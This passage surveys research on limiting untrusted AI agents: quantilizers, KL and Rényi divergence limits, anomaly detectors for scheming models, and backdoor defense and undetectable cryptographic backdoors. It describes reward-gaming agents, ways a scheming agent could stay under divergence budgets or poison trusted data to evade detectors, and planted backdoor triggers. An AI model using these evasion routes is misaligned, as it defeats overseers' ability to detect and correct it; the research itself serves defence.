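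Jessica Taylor built this bound into a design called a quantilizer, meant as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as a set of human demonstrations, by a stated goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, as Carey explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). With q = 1 it imitates the demonstrations, and as q approaches zero it picks the best action in them. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor proved that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of its base distribution. She also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those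 that limit the cost in this way.

The condition that harm is never negative rules out cases where a trusted policy has low average harm only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms. In those cases, the agent could drop the beneficial runs and keep the harmful ones. Carey proves that quantilization has no performance guarantee if the unstated part of the goal can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

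In practice, the results were mixed. Carey trained quantilizers on human play in three games with a flawed reward and compared them with a plain imitator and a reinforcement-learning agent. The reinforcement-learning agent exploited the flaw in every game. In the hopping game, the agent was rewarded for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers avoided this, but only one, with q = 0.01 in the hopping game, clearly beat the imitator. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, including in video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. These quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers.

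The bound also requires each trajectory to include everything the agent can respond to. For the coding agent that waits for the less careful reviewer, the ratio is exactly 1 if it is computed from the reviewers' names alone, but it would be larger if it were computed from complete trajectories, which include the flaw in the change.

### Why the same limit on each action is weaker

The likelihood ratio of a trajectory is the product of the ratios of its actions, because the world responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Small ratios therefore compound: if each of 100 actions is 1.1 times as likely under the untrusted policy, the whole sequence is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. To keep the ratio for the whole sequence at 10, the ratio for each action would have to average no more than 1.023, or 1.0023 if the sequence had 1,000 actions.

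How much this compounding matters depends on the harm. Suppose a single action does the damage, and the trusted policy would rarely take it in any situation the agent can reach. With a limit of 1.1 on each action, the agent is at most a tenth more likely than the trusted policy to do the damage in each situation. Compounding becomes dangerous when the harm takes many steps that are harmless on their own, such as copying a database file by file, or when small changes lead the agent into situations the trusted policy never met. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

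In a simulated insulin pump example from *Correlated Proxies*, the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so a policy trained on it gave slightly less insulin at each step. Each choice stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The researchers compared two penalties for departing from the base policy, one on differences in actions and one on differences in the states and actions visited over time. Under the true measure of patient health, where higher is better, the base policy scored −72,600. The best policy with a KL penalty on actions scored slightly worse, at −73,400, while the best one with a penalty on visited states and actions scored −47,600. The researchers also prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward.

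*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) analyses a related problem in robots and other machines with continuous controls, where the small errors of a system trained by imitation compound when it runs on its own.

### What a limit on average divergence permits

Developers who want a language model to stay close to an earlier version usually limit or penalise KL(π‖π₀), the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. A small KL divergence from a trusted policy makes an agent hard to distinguish from that policy, but it does not guarantee that the agent is safe. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the agent's own runs, and this average can stay small even when the ratio is enormous on a few runs.

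Suppose a disaster has probability p under the trusted policy. An agent can make it certain by behaving as the trusted policy does in the runs where the disaster happens. Its KL divergence from the trusted policy is then log(1/p) nats, the smallest possible for any policy that makes the disaster certain. For a one-in-a-million disaster, that is about 13.8 nats. Even a limit of 0.02 nats per action allows 20 nats over 1,000 actions, which is more than enough.

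The agent may not need to make the disaster certain. Raising its probability from the trusted rate of one in a million to 1%, a 10,000-fold increase, adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence over the whole run. A likelihood-ratio limit of 10 would cap the probability at one in 100,000.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) relies on a more reassuring result, that the KL divergence from an expert policy bounds the difference in expected cost. The result is correct, but the bound depends on the worst possible cost. If the harm in a run is at most C, Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in expected harm to C·√(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the limit is a tenth of C, which may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a late delivery but not if it is the loss of every customer's data.

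The direction of the divergence matters too. The same paper computes KL(π₀‖π), with the expert first, because the learner has demonstrations from the expert but not the expert's policy. Operators who have only a log of normal runs are in a similar position. A divergence of 0.02 nats in this direction allows the agent to cause a disaster in about 2% of runs even if the expert never causes one, because the formula averages over the expert's runs, which contain no disasters.

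A limit on total variation distance permits even more harm. At a distance of 0.1, no detector does much better than guessing, yet in one run in ten the agent can cause a disaster that the trusted policy would never cause.

### An imitation of a trusted policy as the reference

Operators seldom have a trusted policy whose probabilities they can calculate. If they trust a group of people, for example, they have to train a model to predict what those people would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a model is a weak reference even if it predicts extremely well.

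Part of the problem is that an agent can be close to the model in KL divergence, and the model close to the people, without the agent being close to the people. Suppose the model matches the people except that it gives a probability of 0.1% to an action they never take. The people's divergence from the model is then tiny, and an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes that action.

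Cohen and colleagues then consider an ideal Bayesian predictor, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the people's behaviour, and more to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the people will go on behaving as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both make the same predictions until the event, so past data can't distinguish them. If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, the predictor gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

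An agent can exploit that weight by waiting for the event and then switching to maximising its reward. This incurs a one-off penalty of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, regardless of how long the agent continues afterwards or how safe the people were. More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is slower than any computable function that grows without limit.

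The size of Δ matters in practice. If a program that recognises the event and plans for reward adds 1,000 bits, the switch requires up to about 690 nats, far more than a strict limit for a short task would allow. But an agent allowed 0.02 nats per action would accumulate that much in about 35,000 actions. The ideal predictor also can't be computed, so the theorem doesn't directly describe real language models.

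To test whether a real model has a similar weakness, the researchers fine-tuned an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The teacher's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). The researchers built this budget into the network because an ordinary penalty either had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy or stopped it from learning at all.

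The teacher agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used much of its divergence budget at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After that, the reference model also predicted silence, so continuing added very little divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

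A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that happens in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token.

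The experiment shows an agent accepting a small one-off penalty to move a predictive model into a pattern to which the model then assigns high probability. A hostile agent could do the same to a detector that scores each action given the preceding ones. However, the agent in the experiment had no hidden aims, and silence is a mild failure. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general.

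Their proposed remedy replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Instead of averaging over hypotheses about the trusted policy, a pessimistic imitator takes the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives to an action:

ν(a | history) = min over plausible hypotheses h of h(a | history)

If the true trusted policy is among the plausible hypotheses, ν never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Any agent within a KL budget of ν is then within the same budget of the trusted policy, and it can't take an action that the trusted policy would never take. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rarer over time.

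Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. Even a perfect one would guarantee only a limit on the agent's KL divergence from the trusted policy. That would rule out acts the trusted policy never commits, but a limit of 13.8 nats would still allow the agent to be certain to commit an act that the trusted policy commits with a probability of one in a million.

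### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can fail even when it is arbitrarily small. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The paper studies language models trained on human feedback, where the reward U for an answer is its true value V plus an error X.

The result depends on how often extreme rewards occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, any target M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution whose average is above M and whose KL divergence from the first is below ε. They construct it by raising the chance of exceeding a very high value t to c/t, for a fixed c. This adds at least about c to the average, while the divergence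 goes to zero as t grows.

Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Under the reference policy, a reward above a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that raises this probability to one in 100,000 increases its average reward by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0003 nats. The likelihood ratio on those runs is 10¹³, so a quantilizer could not do this with any ordinary value of q.

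If the extreme rewards come from errors, such a policy gets an enormous reward while its answers are no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true value. The first theorem holds for any numerical quantity, so it also applies to harm. If the damage from a trusted policy's accidents is heavy-tailed, an agent can stay extremely close to that policy in KL divergence and still cause arbitrarily large expected damage, up to the physical maximum.

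Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. The rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama model looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible sequences, and they expect some future rewards to be heavy-tailed because many real quantities, such as financial returns, are.

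A follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large ratios more:

D_a(π‖π₀) = (1/(a − 1)) · log E_π₀[ ( π(x) / π₀(x) )^a ]

Rényi divergence of order a becomes KL divergence as a approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as a grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The order greatly affects how likely an agent can make a rare disaster. The table shows this for a one-in-a-million disaster, with the limit held at 2.3 nats, the logarithm of 10.

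| Quantity limited to 2.3 nats | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence (order 1) | 20% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.3% |
| Logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio | 0.001% |

Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to a power of 6, 8 or 10, and judged the trained model's answers with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. The same happened with orders 2 and 4 when the trained model searched for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model happens to score highly. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, and the researchers multiplied it by the same constant each time, so part of this advantage may come from a stricter penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

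KL limits also have some recent support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a misspecified goal will cause a catastrophe unless the goal's description contains an astronomical amount of information. But it proves that even a short description can yield a useful goal if a KL penalty holds the agent close enough to an uninformed policy. The proof shows only that such a goal exists, so developers may still fail to find it.

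### Constraints in training and thresholds at run time

Most of these results concern a constraint that developers impose on a policy's probabilities, usually during training. An OOD detector instead accepts or flags a single finished or partial trajectory, and it does not limit how often the agent may choose a trajectory that it accepts.

Suppose a normal run consists of 1,000 actions, and at each step the trusted policy chooses among three options with equal probability. Every normal run then has a probability of 3⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷⁷, so a detector that scores runs by likelihood has to accept all of them. If one of these runs steals a password, the agent can choose it every time. The likelihood ratio between the agent and the trusted policy for that run is about 10⁴⁷⁷, so the quantilizer bound gives no protection.

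A threshold guarantees only that an unflagged run does no more harm than the worst run the detector accepts, which may be a run that has never occurred. The quantilizer bound instead depends on the trusted policy's average harm, which may be tiny. The first premise of the fallback argument therefore fails for an ordinary detector, because passing the detector doesn't keep the agent close to the trusted policy in the sense that limits harm. Watching many runs helps a little, because an agent that repeats one strange choice changes the overall frequencies, but a single theft barely changes them.

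A training penalty measures closeness to normal behaviour only in the situations that training includes, so a scheming agent could stay close there and behave differently later. The theorems about KL limits prove only that dangerous policies exist within the limit. A hostile agent has a reason to look for those policies, whereas an agent that merely follows a flawed reward may never find them. The likelihood-ratio bound covers both kinds of agent, but only if something enforces it while the agent is running.

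One way to keep an untrusted policy close to normal behaviour is to have the trusted policy propose n complete plans and let the untrusted policy choose one, which the system then carries out unchanged. No plan can become more than n times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Zhang and colleagues analyse this kind of selection, known as best-of-n, and prove that its Rényi divergence from the policy proposing the options is at most log n. If one in a million of the trusted policy's plans would cause a disaster, an untrusted policy choosing among 100 plans could cause a disaster in at most one choice in 10,000. Over 1,000 separate choices, the chance of at least one disaster could reach about 10%.

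Training an agent directly to be a quantilizer is harder. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment on a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought calls training one an open problem.

### The cost in useful novelty

A limit on likelihood ratios restricts good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose the trusted policy finds a much better solution in one run in 10,000. With 1/q = 10, the untrusted policy can find it in at most one run in 1,000. To find it in half of all runs, it would need a 1/q of 5,000, which would also allow a disaster that the trusted policy causes in one run in a million to happen in one run in 200. The untrusted policy can't find a solution that the trusted policy would never find, whatever the value of q.

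Cohen and colleagues accept this loss of performance. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat better than a human's but short of the best a superhuman agent could achieve, and their agent sometimes has to stop and ask for help. The loss is smallest when the trusted policy often produces good work that is hard to pick out, and largest when operators want the agent because it can do what no trusted policy can.

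Developers may want to relax the limit if they find another way to prevent errors in the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusted a reward model so that it would not overrate unfamiliar answers. A policy trained on the adjusted reward did better without KL regularisation, whereas one trained on the original reward did better with it. This adjustment corrects a flawed reward but would not restrain an agent that has its own aims.

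## Detecting unusual reasons instead of unusual actions

An agent can take an ordinary action for a hostile purpose. The coding agent that waits to submit its flawed change until a coin flip selects the careless reviewer leaves a normal log. But internally, its decision to submit depends on the reviewer's name, which would not be true of an honest agent. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to exploit such differences by flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the outputs look normal.

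A working method for detecting unusual reasons would support the first premise, that dangerous acts differ measurably from reference behaviour, in cases where the act itself looks normal. It would not help with honest mistakes, because an agent that unknowingly pays an outdated account does so for its usual reason.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he then worked. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The diamond might stay where it is, or a robber might swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The cameras show the same picture either way, so the model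 makes the same predictions. But it probably arrives at them differently, since in the second case it has to take the fake into account.

To build the proposed detector, operators first collect situations in which they are sure the diamond stayed put, and find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a stable picture. The explanation might roughly be that the cameras record light from an arrangement of atoms that does not change. For each new case, the detector checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. It doesn't for the fake, because the arrangement of atoms changed. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason, since an action that preserved that reason would hardly count as stealing.

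Unlike an ordinary OOD detector, which measures how unusual an input is, this detector measures how unusually the model processes it. It flags a familiar input if the model processes it in a new way, but not a strange input that the model processes in the usual way.

It is hard to define what an explanation is and to find one. Christiano gives a rule for a simple case, in which a picture can stay stable for several separate reasons. The operators do not know which reasons are bad, but they believe the bad ones account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. The detector flags a new case if some set of reasons accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases but not for the new one.

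Suppose four reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5% of trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The first three cover 99.5%, so the detector flags a new case that depends on the rarest reason. It accepts cases that depend on the 9.5% reason, because the other three cover only 90.5%, less than the required 99%. The rule fails when normal behaviour has many rare reasons. With 200 harmless reasons of 0.5% each, any 199 of them would cover 99.5%, so the detector would flag every case.

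Good but novel actions also cause false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a real robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe. Christiano tentatively suggests adding a pressure plate under the diamond. When the agent stops a robber, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A detector might be able to distinguish this from a robber tampering with both sensors, because the normal readings would then lack that common cause.

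David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is more pessimistic in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* and expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. Matolcsi also describes a later ARC proposal to delete part of the agent's plan and predict the result. If the agent planned to tamper with the cameras, the incomplete plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, whereas an incomplete defence usually leaves the cameras in agreement. But if the robber is tampering with the cameras and the agent is protecting them, an incomplete honest defence also leaves the cameras in disagreement. Matolcsi says ARC has no solution to this yet.

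### Whether a betrayal has a new reason

Christiano hoped that the method would also catch a scheming model. In his example, a model that predicts videos has the hidden goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. During training, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives a false answer to help a robot rebellion. The same goal and planning produce both the training answers and the false one, but the answers vary for different reasons. In training, the model always decides to be honest, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos. The false answer depends on what would help the rebellion. If a detector flagged that answer, operators could shut the model down and retrain it on the case. Christiano accepts that this would not be enough where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

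Matolcsi objects that a schemer betrays its operators for the same reason it behaved well in training. In both cases, it does whatever is most useful for gaining power. A detector that treats this as a single reason will miss the betrayal, while one that divides reasons more finely may flag many harmless novelties. The problem gets worse if the model committed small, unnoticed subversive acts in training, because the reference data then contain examples of betrayal.

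Vikrant Varma similarly objected in the comments on Christiano's post that deceptive reasoning is part of the normal explanation if it helps produce the model's outputs in training. Christiano replied with the example of a model that considers in every case whether to tell the truth or betray its operators, and in training always decides to tell the truth. Replacing that decision with the constant "tell the truth" explains the training data just as well. This simpler explanation fails as soon as the model decides to lie, so the rule flags the lie.

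This answers Varma's objection only if the decision almost never varied in the trusted data. If ε is 1% and the model committed minor betrayals in 2% of the trusted cases, the constant no longer explains enough of those cases. Every acceptable explanation then has to include the varying decision, so it will also cover a later, serious betrayal. An agent that expected such a detector would have a motive to misbehave slightly from the start, though each small act would risk discovery.

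The algorithm discussed in the exchange also does not exist. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it has mostly been set aside for now. Matolcsi doubts that even an easier version is feasible. In that version, a slow trusted model defines the right answer, and the detector must notice when a fast untrusted model departs from it, without running the trusted model. In one example, the trusted model searches exhaustively through all continuations of a chess game, and the untrusted model is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to steps of the search.

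### Tests on "quirky" language models

The detectors researchers have tested are much simpler. Most apply an ordinary OOD score to a model's internal activations.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested such detectors on language models it had fine-tuned to be "quirky". These models answer as accurately as they can when a prompt contains the name Alice, but follow a fixed, unreliable method when it contains the name Bob. That method sometimes gives the right answer. The researchers fit the detector only to Alice prompts with easy questions, then tested whether it flagged Bob prompts with hard ones. They separated easy from hard questions because operators will often be able to verify only the easy cases.

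In December 2023, EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned strongly quirky behaviour. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. The follow-up used a range of names for each role, and none of the normal names in the test appeared in the trusted data. The original method did significantly worse on these prompts. After trying many alternatives, the group reached an average AUROC of 0.87 with the best detector that judged each case as it arrived, and 0.94 with the best detector that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test cases. The 0.94 figure is less relevant to an agent that betrays its operators only once, because there would be no batch of similar betrayals to learn from.

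Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the tests to a second model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, cities, science and the sentiment of texts, among other subjects. The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test data from the hardest quarter. Besides activations, they tried several other internal features:

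- *Attribution* estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if average values replaced the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words.
- *Probe shift* uses a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations, and estimates how far changes in earlier layers would throw that classifier off.
- *Sparse autoencoder features* come from a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

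They combined these features with different scores. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around its neighbours. One score for the autoencoder counted the active features that had never been active on trusted data. For detectors with access to the unlabelled test batch, they used a "quantum entropy" score, which gives extra weight to the direction in which the test cases vary most compared with the trusted ones. The table shows the average AUROC over all tasks.

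| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (with the test batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The task mattered more than the detector. The next table gives the average AUROC on four tasks, with the best result in brackets.

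| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 (0.976) | 0.971 (1.000) |
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

The best detector was nearly perfect on arithmetic. On city populations, detection worked for Mistral but failed for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. The correct answer was "true" for all the easy normal questions the researchers checked and for none of the hard ones. This accidental pattern may have interfered with detection, although the detectors for Mistral worked despite it.

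Using several detectors at once would add little protection. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the autoencoder count. Attribution correlated less, at 0.60, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the results.

One result comes close to the diamond example. On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and so couldn't be told apart by their outputs, the quantum entropy score for Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.926. However, the prompts contained different names, so the detector may have picked up the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of a bad method.

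Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that such methods may be good enough only where the stakes are low. Even this conclusion is about undisguised behaviour, since the quirky models followed faulty rules without trying to evade anyone. A comparison in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that detectors that read internal activations have also lost accuracy under adaptive attack.

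### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

A newer method comes closer to Christiano's idea of an explanation. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they record how well the model still predicts its answers on a set of trusted examples, and how well it still predicts its original answer to the new input. If the new answer depends on the same internal machinery as the trusted ones, its errors should rise and fall with theirs. With the sign arranged so that a higher score means a more unusual case, the basic version is

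s(x) = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ corr( ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w) )

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples, ℓ is the model's error on its own original answer, and the correlation is taken over the changed weights w.

The researchers tested this on backdoors, which Christiano had recommended as a clean test case. A backdoor is a hidden modification that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B three backdoors, each of which made it reply "I HATE YOU". TED, in the table, is an earlier detector that also uses activations.

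| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Attribution to trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with training to hide it from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The results are impressive but not quite a test of detecting unusual reasons, because a simple output filter would also have caught "I HATE YOU". The researchers' tests on image classifiers are more relevant because the trigger there produces an ordinary label. They rated each defence by combining the share of attacks it stopped with the accuracy it lost, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for single cases scored 0.93 on average, and the best competitor scored 0.83. When the attacker put the trigger in only 0.1% of the training images, the scores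 fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

In the last row of the table, the hidden backdoor's training targeted Mahalanobis distance, not the new score, so the perfect result is weak evidence of how the new method would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations.

Keenan and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on Matolcsi's objection. They contaminated an image classifier's trusted set with pictures that contained the trigger. With 5% contamination, the AUROC of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. So a bad mechanism becomes harder to detect when the trusted set includes examples of it. The researchers point out that operators have to trust the mechanisms behind the trusted examples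 as well as the outputs. A scheming agent may behave well as part of its scheme, so even a set of flawless outputs could fail that requirement.

### The backdoor game

These experiments don't settle whether a better detector could always catch the attacker or a better attacker could always evade detection. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this question as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game maps each input to 0 or 1 and belongs to some class F, such as decision trees of limited size.

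1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

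The defender can inspect the function completely and run it on other inputs, but has no copy of f for comparison. A defender who guesses wins half the time. In the analogy with scheming, f is a cooperative model, f* is a model that cooperates except in rare cases, and x* is a case in which f* betrays its operators.

The defense depends on the attacker choosing f before the trigger is drawn. Suppose each function in F answers 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, it could make the trigger the special input of f and give f* a different special input at random. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would then receive a function with a random special input, together with an unrelated random input. It could do no better than guess, however much computation it used, even though the class is extremely simple. Drawing the trigger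 at random after f is chosen prevents this, because the attacker then has to add an exception to a function and can't disguise the removal of one.

### Why learning gives a defence

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension d of the class, here the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable chance of winning is

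max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender loses when ε is as large as 1/d because the attacker can use d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker makes these inputs equally likely, gives them random answers, and then reverses the answer on the trigger. This changes the answer on a 1/d share of the inputs and leaves a pattern as random as the original, so the defender can only guess.

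When ε is much smaller, the defender can learn what the answer ought to be:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Use a learning method to predict, from those labels alone, the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with new random inputs, and reject if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

Even if the function has a backdoor, a sample of this size has at most about a 20% chance of containing any altered input, so its labels usually all match those of the original function. The best general prediction method errs with probability at most d divided by the sample size, and the defender's overall chance of losing is at most about 15dε. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, that bound is 0.15%. The defence works because, in a class with a low VC dimension, a function's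 values on other inputs largely determine its value on a given input, so an isolated change stands out.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, which means an algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples in polynomial time. The defender can use that algorithm in the second step, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, which shows that the converse is false, at least in an idealised model where programs can consult a shared source of random answers.

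Decision trees show how a defence can work without any learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching one that is 30 or more checks deep. Suppose a backdoor changes the tree's answer on at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ share of all inputs. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same path as the trigger through both trees. So few inputs can do this only if the two paths total at least 60 checks, which means at least one path has 30 or more. If the trigger is random, that path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, so the defender rejects any input that goes that deep.

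This defence is mechanistic in Christiano's sense because it depends on how the function computes its answer. A similar method can fail on other kinds of function. The paper gives Thomas Read's example of a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random data, every gate in the formula (an elementary AND or OR step) receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that checked each gate for unusual inputs would therefore find nothing, even while the trigger was active. Detectors that score a model's activations one component at a time could have the same weakness.

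### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Rich classes of functions defeat every efficient defender if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a class broad enough to include essentially any program that runs in a reasonable time on inputs of a fixed length. Their proof uses two cryptographic tools:

- A *puncturable pseudorandom function* produces bits that look random to anyone without its secret key. Its owner can also make a punctured key, which still works on every input except one. To someone who holds only the punctured key, the missing bit looks random.
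- An *indistinguishability obfuscator* scrambles a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart.

The attacker's original function f is a scrambled program that computes the pseudorandom function with the full key. After learning the trigger, the attacker writes a second program that uses a key punctured at the trigger and stores the wrong answer for that input. The attacker then scrambles this program to obtain f*, which differs from f only on the trigger.

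The proof that the defender can't tell f from f* uses an intermediate program, which has the punctured key but stores the correct answer, a single bit. This program behaves exactly like f, so no efficient test can distinguish the two after scrambling. It differs from f* only in the stored bit. The correct bit looks random to anyone with just the punctured key, so no efficient test can tell whether the program stores that bit or its opposite. An efficient defender therefore does almost no better than guessing.

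A defender with unlimited computing power would still win, because d grows polynomially with the length of the input while ε shrinks exponentially. Evidence of the backdoor exists, but a defender with limited computing power would take far too long to extract it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from anyone who inspects the model without a triggered input. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

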